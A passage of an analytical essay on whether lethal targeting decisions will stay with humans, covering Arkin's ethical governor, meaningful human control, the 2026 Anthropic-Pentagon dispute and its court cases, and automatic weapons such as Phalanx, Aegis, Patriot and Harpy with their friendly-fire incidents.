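Arkin's team demonstrated the governor on a simulated aircraft. In one scenario, the aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside its permitted attack zone. The control program proposed an attack, and the governor blocked it because the soldiers were in a cemetery, which counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point from which a large bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it permitted the strike.

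The demonstrations show that engineers can turn some legal rules into working code, but not that a weapon could apply those rules in battle, because the designers assumed that the aircraft could identify what was in front of it. The hospital was on the map, but a family sheltering in a barn would not be, and the prohibition on killing them would not protect them unless the sensors detected them. The taxi example also shows that the governor did not remove the moral trade-off, because the people who filled in the table had decided in advance how much harm to bystanders attacking a convoy was worth.

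A companion program by Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) addressed responsibility for lethal attacks and what might happen if operators could override the system. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that a message would go to military lawyers for review after the action, which he hoped would discourage soldiers from illegal attacks. When Hyman asked whether the Pentagon would use the governor, Arkin did not know. The project is evidence that capable engineers will work on delegating the decision if they think it could save lives, but not that any army fielded the result.

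### Whether fixing the conditions is making the decision

Somebody had to write the governor's rules, and somebody has to order a drone to attack only tanks, and only in one valley before noon. If the software then finds a tank and fires, the person who gave the order could reasonably be said to have made the decision or to have avoided it.

Legal scholars and philosophers disagree about whether a person must decide on each attack. Mark Roorda holds that people keep enough control if commanders follow NATO's targeting procedures before launch, even when nobody takes part in the attack itself. Asaro argues that an operator must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject timing as the test. Their account of "meaningful human control", the standard that many states want in a treaty, sets two necessary conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

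Tracking requires the weapon to respond to the relevant human reasons for and against an attack, and to the facts that bear on them. It must do so even if the facts were different. If children were near the target, for example, the system would have to register them and behave as the responsible people would want. A weapon that usually hits the right targets can still fail this requirement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that was very successful at telling wolves from huskies, but did it by detecting snow in the background. A drone could similarly succeed in recognising enemy tanks by the kind of field they tend to be parked in.

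Tracing requires at least one person involved in the weapon's design or use to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. The same person must have both kinds of understanding, so nobody meets the condition if the programmers know the software's weaknesses but consider its use the army's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the software.

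Having a human in the loop does not guarantee that either condition is met. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on has approved the shot without controlling it in any meaningful sense. A weapon can also meet both conditions and still do terrible things. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has control over it, which is why the commander is guilty.

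The missile defence can probably meet both conditions. A captain would have few reasons to spare an object diving at the ship unless it turned out to be an aircraft or friendly, and engineers can design the system to look for signs of that. The captain also knows what the system does and is on board to answer for it. The jammed drone does less well on tracking. If the tank's crew climbed out with their hands up, the commander would want to stop the attack, but software that matches vehicle shapes would continue it. The fully automatic version of Perimeter would do worst. A General Staff that had switched it on might have wanted to hold back if it learned that one rogue officer had fired the first missile, but the sensors could not have detected who fired it.

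A person who fixes the conditions makes a real decision about a kind of situation. That decision can stand in for one about the individual target only if the conditions cover most of the facts that would have changed the person's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that designers can help by simplifying the surroundings, as when a city gives self-driving cars their own lanes. Evacuating a zone does something similar for a drone, although an enemy has good reason to make the surroundings confusing again. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that robotic systems of their time would not be under meaningful human control if allowed to start attacks unsupervised in unstructured surroundings. They leave open that future systems could be, for the right kinds of operation.

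Even when people set the conditions for an attack, the software makes the go/no-go decision about the particular tank, so such weapons count against the prediction that designers will keep the decision to fire with people. If setting the conditions always counted as making the decision, a person would also decide each time somebody stepped on a mine, and no weapon could ever count against the prediction. Meaningful human control is a standard for judging whether delegating the decision is acceptable.

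### Whether a mode for rare cases will stay rare

Even people who accept delegation in the missile case may oppose building it for the drone, because they expect an army to use the mode far more widely once it exists. Once the software is written, using it in another area adds almost no expense. The officer who declares a zone clear of civilians may be the same officer who wants to attack there. Some of the conditions for using the mode are also common. Jamming is routine in Ukraine, so a mode that switches on whenever the link fails could become the normal way to fight.

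An army can also create the need for delegation by buying more drones than its people can supervise. In the city strike, suppose that better software has raised *p* to 0.92. With enough staff to check every target, checking is still well worth doing, since it prevents 0.64 of harm and loses only 0.046 of value. Now suppose that the army launches so many drones that the staff can check only one flagged target in ten, and the other nine opportunities expire. Then *a* falls to 0.095 and *r* rises to 0.98. Checking now prevents 0.78 of harm but loses 0.83 of value, so removing the check brings a net gain, even though the city is no emptier and the software is no better. The army could hire more staff or launch fewer drones, but either would reduce the advantage it bought the drones for.

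CSIS analysts look at the crew that a single small-drone strike needs and conclude that "software is the only way out". They recommend a supervised expansion of autonomy in which people move from being in the loop to being on the loop, and they expect the military to expand autonomy gradually as it learns where the systems fail. They also argue that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" while Russia learns from every engagement.

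Defenders of narrow delegation reply that designers can physically confine an autonomous mode. A missile defence bolted to a ship cannot attack trucks in a town, and a seeker that homes only on radar emissions cannot attack a bus without radar. Perimeter had a particularly strong lock, because the radio station could not act alone until the General Staff had sent it part of the unlock codes. According to Ryabikhin, the commander of Russia's rocket forces confirmed in 2011 that the system was still on duty. It has outlasted the Cold War without any known real launch, which suggests that governments can confine a dangerous mode for decades if they fear it enough.

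A cheap drone is much harder to confine. Its search area, time limit and target list are usually software settings, and a technician who can change them for one mission can change them for the next. The Department of Defense requires anti-tamper mechanisms appropriate to the danger, but these mainly stop outsiders, and the objection is about the army that owns the drone. The battery sets a firm time limit. A geographical boundary is less dependable because the drone needs its position to stay inside, and the jammer that cuts its radio link may also block its satellite navigation. Unless it has another way to find its position, it may leave the evacuated zone without detecting that it has done so.

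Legal limits can cover some of what hardware cannot. The American rule that a new setting or target requires a new senior review could keep a mode confined to its approved uses if officials enforce it during a war. But the Pentagon can waive the review for urgent military need, and such a need is likely in a war where jamming keeps bringing down the drones.

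## What engineers and companies have said, refused and agreed to build

Both arguments are predictions about how designers will behave. There is now a good deal of evidence from surveys, pledges and contracts, but most of it shows what designers think or will sign, and much less shows what they have built.

### Surveys of researchers and engineers

The best-known survey dates from autumn 2019, when Baobao Zhang and colleagues questioned 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The results came out in 2021. Asked whether they supported or opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, 58 per cent were strongly opposed. Respondents objected much less to work on military logistics. Only about one in six of those invited took part, so people with strong views may be overrepresented.

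People in industry seem less hostile, although they were asked different questions. At about the same time, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University surveyed 160 American AI professionals on working with the Pentagon in general. About 38 per cent felt positive about it and 24 per cent negative. In a 2022 study by the RAND Corporation, about a third of respondents from large Silicon Valley companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. Such uses can include weapons that need a person to approve every shot, so that figure does not measure opposition to delegating the decision to software.

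All three surveys predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which may have changed many engineers' views on weapons work. No newer survey appears to have asked engineers directly who should decide whether to fire.

Even a new survey would be weak evidence of what engineers will do. Respondents can tell a researcher that they oppose a weapon without giving anything up, and they may picture very different machines when they read "lethal autonomous weapon". The researchers who publish conference papers are also not the people who write drone software. Building a weapon doesn't require the consent of the whole profession either. If 58 per cent of Zhang's sample were strongly opposed, about 220 people were not, and a few dozen engineers can build a drone that recognises tanks.

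### Pledges and the Google protest

In 2015 thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter, organised by the Future of Life Institute, that called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The proposed ban did not cover defensive weapons. Signatories of the institute's 2018 pledge, including Google DeepMind, promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Nobody could enforce the pledge, and most signatories had no arms business.

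The same year, several thousand Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone video. Maven's software helped analysts and did not fire weapons, so the staff were objecting to something much milder than letting software decide to kill. In response, Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out building weapons. The Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors, including the software company Palantir. In February 2025, less than seven years after publishing the principles, Google removed the pledge not to build weapons.

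### The contract Anthropic would not sign

A refusal is better evidence than a pledge when the company loses something by refusing, and Anthropic made such a refusal in February 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. By January 2026 the usage policy for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic could enforce these limits only through the contract. It could not see what the military asked Claude to do or switch off a deployed model.

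The Pentagon did not object at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received contracts with the same maximum value, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

The dispute began that autumn, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses", a demand that Hegseth extended to all AI contracts in his January memorandum. Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions, those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged drafts for three months with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.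 The under secretary also takes part in the Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons.

Michael gave his reasons on a podcast, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. He said he had put one scenario after another to the company and been offered an exception each time, but "I can't predict for the next 20 years" what the military might need. He wanted a supplier who was "not going to wig out in the middle". This is a fair complaint from someone who has to plan around a product, but it is also about who sets the limits, and he could have made it about any restriction.

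Amodei and Hegseth met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said no vendor would hold a veto over the department. If Anthropic did not accept the clause by the afternoon of 27 February, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out these threats contradicted each other, since Hegseth would be treating Claude as a danger in one case and as indispensable in the other.

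The Pentagon offered compromise wording, but Anthropic rejected it, saying it came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will" (Fortune, 2026). On 26 February Amodei publicly refused and offered to help the military move to another supplier.

### Whether Anthropic objected in principle

In its own documents, the company objects to using present models in fully autonomous weapons, though many people took this as a stand against machines that kill. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei describes these weapons as ones that choose and attack targets with no person in the loop, and writes that even they "may prove critical for our national defense". He objects that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them today. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable,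 but it had not accepted.

Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, issued the next day, gives a separate reason for each exception. It says mass domestic surveillance "constitutes a violation of fundamental rights", which better software would not change. The company refuses autonomous weapons because current models would endanger soldiers and civilians.

Besides reliability, Amodei wanted oversight and "proper guardrails, which don't exist today", so a more accurate model might not have been enough for him. In an essay that January he had called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies, and Anthropic told the court that dropping its essential limits would contradict its "deeply held values". But somebody could eventually meet each of these conditions, so Amodei's refusal gives little support to the prediction that designers will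 always keep the decision with people.

### The missile question

Reporters traced part of the quarrel to a hypothetical attack. Michael had asked whether the military could use Claude to help stop a missile headed for the United States, and officials said that Amodei's answer appalled them. Albergotti (2026) first reported this in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) later gave a fuller version, and Michael has since given two accounts himself.

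| Who gave the account | When it happened | Missile | Anthropic's reported answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People familiar with the administration, in Albergotti | Early December 2025 | Hypersonic | Check with the company during the attack |
| A defence official, in The Philadelphia Inquirer | January 2026 | Intercontinental ballistic, in a nuclear scenario | Call us and we will work it out |
| Michael, in a court declaration | 4 December 2025 | Not specified | The military would have to call in real time for an exception |
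| Michael, on the podcast | During the talks | Chinese hypersonic, 90 seconds away | "OK, we'll give you an exception for that" |

Anthropic called the story that Amodei had told officials to ask for permission "patently false". A spokesman told Albergotti that every version of the company's proposed contract would have let Claude support "missile defense and similar uses". Anthropic has not denied that Michael asked the question.

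Michael's declaration is the best evidence for the version that damages Anthropic, because he made it formally and gave a date. But he said on a podcast that the company agreed to an exception for the missile, which supports Anthropic on the more important point. Both accounts could be true if Amodei first suggested handling exceptions case by case and later accepted a standing one, though that would still conflict with Anthropic's claim about every draft. No recording or transcript of the meeting is public. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage policy.

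The two sides still dispute what Amodei said in the room, but they agree that Anthropic ended up willing to allow missile defence. According to Albergotti, Amodei repeated at the February meeting with Hegseth that the military could use Claude to automate missile defence. Michael's other example was a laser that shoots down drones above a base full of sleeping soldiers. People use contrived cases like these to justify narrow delegation, and the company best known for refusing autonomous weapons conceded missile defence within months. Michael says it also offered an exception for a drone swarm.

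### The government's response

On the afternoon of 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it, even business unrelated to defence. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said in a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer that the solution was to cancel the contract.

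The formal designation followed on 3 March. Michael had argued for it in a four-page memorandum, saying that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain", and had become hostile in the press. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation, which news reports identify as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic told the Pentagon that it had no objection to that use of Claude.

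In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei denied wanting any part in operational decisions. Michael's own conduct is also hard to reconcile with his memorandum. On 4 March, two days after he described the company as an unacceptable threat, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two statutes

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two places. It did so on 9 March.

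One law, from the defence code, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The district court in California suspended the measures on 26 March. On 27 August it ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, holding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair hearing. Government lawyers had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The judge accepted that the Pentagon could buy AI from whomever it liked.

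The other is a 2018 procurement law. Congress assigned cases under it to the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled against Anthropic by two to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the judgment. The law refers to "any person" who may manipulate a product, and the majority held that the person's motives do not matter. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

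On that reasoning, almost any company that trains its own models could qualify as a risk once it refuses a term the Pentagon considers essential. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. She thought Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions.

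Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November. Writing that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely because the court had reversed similar rulings before. For now, the designation under the 2018 law stands, while the California court has set the other one aside.

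Neither court considered whether software should be allowed to decide to fire, but their rulings affect what a refusal costs. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The surviving designation is narrower than those measures, but another company's lawyers would still have to advise it that refusing could cost more than the contract.

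### What the other laboratories accepted

Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to the Pentagon's terms, according to Michael. In late February officials said that Google's and OpenAI's agreements covered unclassified work and that xAI had also signed for classified systems. OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks within hours of the action against Anthropic (Failure First, 2026). A few days later its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy" and announced a revision that limited surveillance.

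OpenAI said that it had also kept a limit on weapons. The contract language it published lets the military use its models for all lawful purposes, except to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This limit is weaker than it seems, because a tank-hunting drone that had passed both senior reviews might not breach it, and the department can rewrite the policy. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, and later apologised for its tone.

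A company can accept such terms without building a weapon. OpenAI and Google sell general-purpose models, which a military may use to summarise intelligence or plan supplies, and Michael said autonomous uses would be real "someday". DW reports that Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the department did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but "involvement" could mean as little as a commander's order to launch. By accepting the terms, the companies gave up the right to object to later military uses they dislike.

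Some of their employees wanted them to keep that right. More than 100 Google workers wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for limits like Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026). Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington appeal. The Google letter had far fewer signatures than the Maven protest. It does not appear to have changed Google's position, since Michael was still listing Google among the companies that had agreed about a week later.

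### What the makers of armed drones say

The laboratories' work is some way removed from the firing of weapons, but companies that make armed drones must decide whether to write a function that finds and attacks targets. Their public assurances commit them to less than they seem to.

Trae Stephens, a co-founder of Anduril, said in 2024 that there should be an "accountable, responsible party in the loop" for all decisions that could involve killing. When TechCrunch asked what he meant, the company said that someone had to be accountable, but that a person need not always make the decision. This position is weaker than the assurance Anduril's chief executive gave about the Altius drones. Brandon Tseng promised for Shield AI that a human will always make the lethal decision, but his promise also left open what humans might later allow.

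Helsing, a German company that supplies Ukraine, advertises that its HX-2 strike drone can search for and engage targets without a data connection. It also says that a human operator stays "in or on the loop" for all critical decisions. Being "on the loop" can mean watching while the drone attacks by itself. The two claims are compatible if the operator picks the target before the connection is lost. If the drone is still searching at that point, nobody can approve its choice or stop it.

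Ukrainian companies tend to be more open about their plans, because jamming destroys so many of their drones. The Fourth Law, a Kyiv company, sells a guidance module that takes over after the pilot locks on to a target. Its founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, presents this as an early step towards drones that find and engage targets themselves. Swarmer, which writes software for groups of drones, says a person still authorises the strike.

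None of these companies has made an enforceable promise never to build a weapon that chooses its own targets. Their statements are better evidence of what customers and the public want to hear than of what the companies will build. The statements do show that a human decision is still a selling point, which gives the companies some reason to keep one. But a company that has built the search function has already done the engineering that, under the first prediction, it would refuse to do.

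### Why refusal by most is not refusal by all

Suppose that 50 suppliers are able to write the software for a drone that selects and attacks tanks, and that each independently refuses with probability 0.95. These numbers are invented, and they are generous to the view that engineers will refuse. The probability that all 50 refuse is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

There is about a 92 per cent chance that at least one supplier agrees, and on average two or three will. For a 90 per cent chance that all of them refuse, each would have to have about a 99.8 per cent chance of refusing.

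Real suppliers' refusals tend to go together, because suppliers hire from the same universities, sell to the same governments and read the same news. There might, for example, be an even chance of two climates of opinion, one in which each supplier refuses with probability 0.999 and another in which each refuses with probability 0.901. The average is still 0.95, but the chance that all 50 refuse rises to about 0.48, because in the first climate all 50 will probably refuse. This is the best argument for professional pledges and treaties, which try to influence every supplier at once.

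One supplier's refusal can also make others more likely to agree. It leaves business for a rival to pick up, and when most suppliers refuse, the buyer can offer the remaining ones more money. OpenAI's announcement came within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. The government can also deter suppliers from refusing by punishing one company, and those that were wavering are then likely to give in together.

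Suppliers also differ in how reluctant they are. The chance that all of them refuse cannot be higher than the chance that the most willing one does, however closely their decisions are linked. If one capable company has only a 0.2 probability of refusing, the chance that all 50 refuse is at most 0.2, whatever the other 49 sign. Some companies exist to sell weapons, and a government that finds no willing company can hire engineers itself.

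A shared refusal is more plausible when there are few suppliers. If four suppliers each independently refused with probability 0.95, all four would refuse about 81 per cent of the time. The most advanced language models may have that few suppliers, although in 2026 three of the four American laboratories with large Pentagon contracts accepted the Pentagon's terms. Far more companies can write software that recognises a tank, so a shared refusal to build it is less plausible.

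The calculation covers only the supply of engineers willing to build a weapon that decides by itself. They would have no customers if armed forces insisted on approving every shot, but armed forces have been buying some weapons of that kind for decades.

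## Weapons in service that fire without approval of each shot

The US Navy tested an automatic gun called Phalanx at sea in 1977. Production began a year later, with orders for 23 guns for American ships and 14 for foreign militaries, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*. The gun could pick out an incoming missile and shoot at it without anyone pulling a trigger. Engineers built it without machine learning, because few other objects fly straight at a warship at several hundred metres a second.

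### How long a crew has to decide

A crew has less time to decide whether to fire than the missile takes to arrive. Suppose, for illustration, that a ship first detects a missile at 25 kilometres and its radar needs 10 seconds to establish a reliable track. The ship's interceptor averages 1,000 metres a second, and the captain wants to destroy the missile at least 5 kilometres away. If the captain also wants time for a second shot in case the first misses, the first interception has to happen further out, say at 10 kilometres.

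| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 700 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time until it hits the ship | 83 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Time to decide, with one shot | 52 seconds | 14 seconds |
| Time to decide, with room for a second shot | 30 seconds | 1 second |

A captain could reasonably approve a shot at a single slow missile. Eight slow missiles arriving together would leave the captain six or seven seconds for each, and a fast missile leaves almost no time if the ship is to have a second chance to hit it. Ships therefore need automatic fire for fast or simultaneous attacks, though a ship may spend years at sea without meeting either.

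Ballistic missiles launched from further away can give more warning. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) list flight times of three to four minutes for one Iraqi type and six to seven minutes for another, but a battery has only the time left after its radar detects the missile.

### Phalanx

The crew chooses a Phalanx gun's mode beforehand and decides whether to hold its fire. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) gives an example from the cruiser USS Vincennes. On the day of the shootdown, one of the ship's two Phalanx guns was out of order. The other was in an automatic anti-aircraft mode with "hold fire" on, presumably so that it could track aircraft without shooting at them.

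Once the crew releases the hold, an engagement runs as follows:

1. The gun's search radar detects an object.
2. The computer evaluates whether the object is a threat. Public descriptions of the gun mention its speed, whether it is getting closer, and whether its course could bring it into the ship.
3. A second radar tracks the object. The gun fires 20-millimetre rounds, and the computer corrects the aim by comparing the paths of the rounds and the target.
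4. The computer assesses whether the target is destroyed and stops firing.

A sailor can stop the gun at any point but has little time to do so, so in practice the crew make their choice when they release the hold. Phalanx is the last layer of defence against missiles, and its effective range is only about 1.5 kilometres. A missile covers that distance in five seconds at 300 metres a second and in about two at 700.

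In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett was in automatic mode when the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar. The gun fired at the chaff and hit the Missouri.

Engineers later gave the crew a larger role when targets are harder to recognise. RTX, the gun's manufacturer, says on its page *Last line of defense* that the Block 1B version has an infrared camera and control stations where operators can identify a target by sight before firing. The Navy can use this version against helicopters and fast boats, which may be civilian.

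### Aegis

Aegis is the combat system of American cruisers and destroyers. It connects each ship's radar, computers and missiles, and can track more than 100 targets, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships, writes that Aegis's automation "minimizes operator dependency".

The crew controls this automation by writing rules called doctrine statements. Each one describes a kind of target and the action the system should take when a tracked object fits the description. A crew expecting sea-skimming missiles from the north might write a rule for unidentified objects coming from that direction, below a certain height and above a certain speed. The action can be a warning on a screen or a launch.

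In his 2018 book *Army of None*, former Pentagon policy official Paul Scharre describes four settings for the Aegis shipboard weapon system. Three require a person to act before the ship launches a missile. In the fourth, Auto-Special, Aegis compares each track with the rules and fires at any that match unless someone intervenes. The crew can stop it by ordering the system to hold fire or by turning a key that disconnects the launchers.

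On the Vincennes, the officer in charge of air defence passed on the order to engage, the missile supervisor asked for confirmation and pressed a button marked "firing authorize", and the captain turned a key. The engineers of the ship's Aegis system built in both this chain of human approvals and a way to fire without it.

### Patriot

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system, and 18 countries operate it, according to CSIS's *Patriot*. A typical battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. When the radar detects an object, the software classifies it as an aircraft or a type of missile, using its flight path and other characteristics, including whether it answers an electronic query known as identification friend or foe (IFF). Friendly aircraft carry equipment that replies to this query automatically.

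In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with 35 years' experience of the Patriot missile system, describes how its firing modes work. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only after an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. In either mode, the operator can abort the missile in flight. The crew can also put the launchers on standby to prevent them from firing.

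An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that his colleagues had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from the logic of Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once Safeguard was authorised to start, its computer controlled nearly all of the fighting. This made sense in a nuclear war high above any airliner, but Patriot works lower down, among friendly and civilian aircraft. When the army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use the automatic mode.

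The army changed its practice after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley reports that the apparent success made the army complacent. It reduced crews' training and experience, and kept using automatic mode. He warned of the danger in a 1992 paper, but failed to persuade the people who developed the system and its training. The engineers had included automatic mode for rare emergencies, and within about seven years it was becoming normal practice. This is good evidence for the worry that an army will use an autonomous mode more widely once it has one.

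### Harpy and CAPTOR

Missile defences respond to attacks. Engineers have also built weapons that search for a class of target, and these are more like the tank-hunting drone.

The Israeli Harpy is a drone that attacks radars and can fly for more than two hours. Its crew programs a search area and launches it from a truck. It flies there, listens for radar signals, compares them with a stored library of enemy types and dives into a transmitter that matches. By most accounts, the original model has no link through which an operator could approve the attack or call it off.

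CAPTOR, an American naval mine that entered service in 1979, was a torpedo in a capsule moored in deep water. Its sensors listened for submarines, and when a sound matched the stored profile, the capsule released the torpedo, which then homed on the submarine. Its designers meant it to ignore surface ships.

| | Phalanx | Patriot in automatic mode | Harpy | CAPTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it can strike | Within about 1.5 km | Within tens of kilometres | Possibly hundreds of kilometres from its crew | In the waters around the mine |
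| How long it can operate unattended | Not normally unattended | Not normally unattended | Hours | Months |
| Civilians at risk | Those in aircraft or boats close to the ship | Airline passengers | People near the radar | Few, since nearly all submarines are military |
| Can a person stop it? | Yes, within seconds | Yes, even after launch | Apparently not | Not in practice |

Harpy poses the greater danger to civilians because no one can tell from a radar signal who is near the transmitter. An enemy could move a mobile radar beside a block of flats after the drone is launched, which would make the commander's estimate of the risk out of date. The deep ocean has few bystanders, so CAPTOR could wait much longer with less danger to them. But it might still sink a neutral submarine, or an enemy one after a ceasefire.

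Israel's engineers restored the operator's role in the Harop, the successor to the Harpy. It carries a camera and a data link, so an operator can choose a target on a screen and abort the attack. It can also hit targets that do not emit radar signals. As with the later Phalanx, the engineers allowed for human judgment when they widened the range of targets.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. The first was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that its flight path met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars. The battery queried the aircraft, received no reply and fired in what its crew believed was self-defence.

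Several failures had to coincide. The criteria were too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of only those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, and the airmen had no warning. The battery lacked the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had a poor view of what else was in the sky.

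The crew had about a minute to decide. FlightGlobal reports that they were newly trained and watching up to 50 tracks. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

The British inquiry, which had witness statements, describes a crew that chose to launch, so the Tornado case is probably better evidence of people accepting a wrong classification than of software firing by itself. Some accounts, including *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, instead present it as a case in which operators failed to override a machine.

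The second shootdown, of a US Navy F/A-18, is a clearer case of automatic fire. Hawley reports that after the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before each shot, so they left the batteries in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby. Radar interference then produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the reported missile and found the F/A-18.

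An army board thought the officer had enough information to abort the missile in flight and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considered this judgement hindsight. The officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The improvised safeguard had also turned an ordinary order to prepare into an order to fire. Much of the fault therefore lay in how commanders had combined the two settings.

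The Defense Science Board (2005) counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles during the 30-day campaign. The two wrongful engagements amounted to about one for every 20,000 flights, an error rate that would have looked excellent in a laboratory. But they were also two of eleven engagements, or 18 per cent, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. Nearly everything in the sky was friendly, so even rare errors made up a large share of the engagements.

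The board concluded that crews needed more control over the system. It judged the largely automatic procedures suitable for heavy missile attacks, which Iraq never mounted. Twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of aircraft, according to an army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

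After the second shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because crews facing ballistic missiles often have too little time to ask. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017. Armed forces can therefore take back a decision they have delegated, at least when few enemy missiles are coming. Pentagon rules had required "positive human control" of such systems for about 20 years, but in Hawley's experience this could mean little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

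### The airliner shot down by USS Vincennes

People can make the same kind of mistake even with better information. On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner, killing about 290 people.

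Aegis had tracked the aircraft correctly. The airliner was climbing steadily within its air corridor and transmitting a civilian code. But an operator had kept his IFF equipment set to the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds after the airliner left, and probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. He reported an F-14 fighter. Shortly before the captain decided to fire, another operator began reporting that the aircraft was descending. The officer advising the captain passed this on without checking the altitude on the display in front of him.

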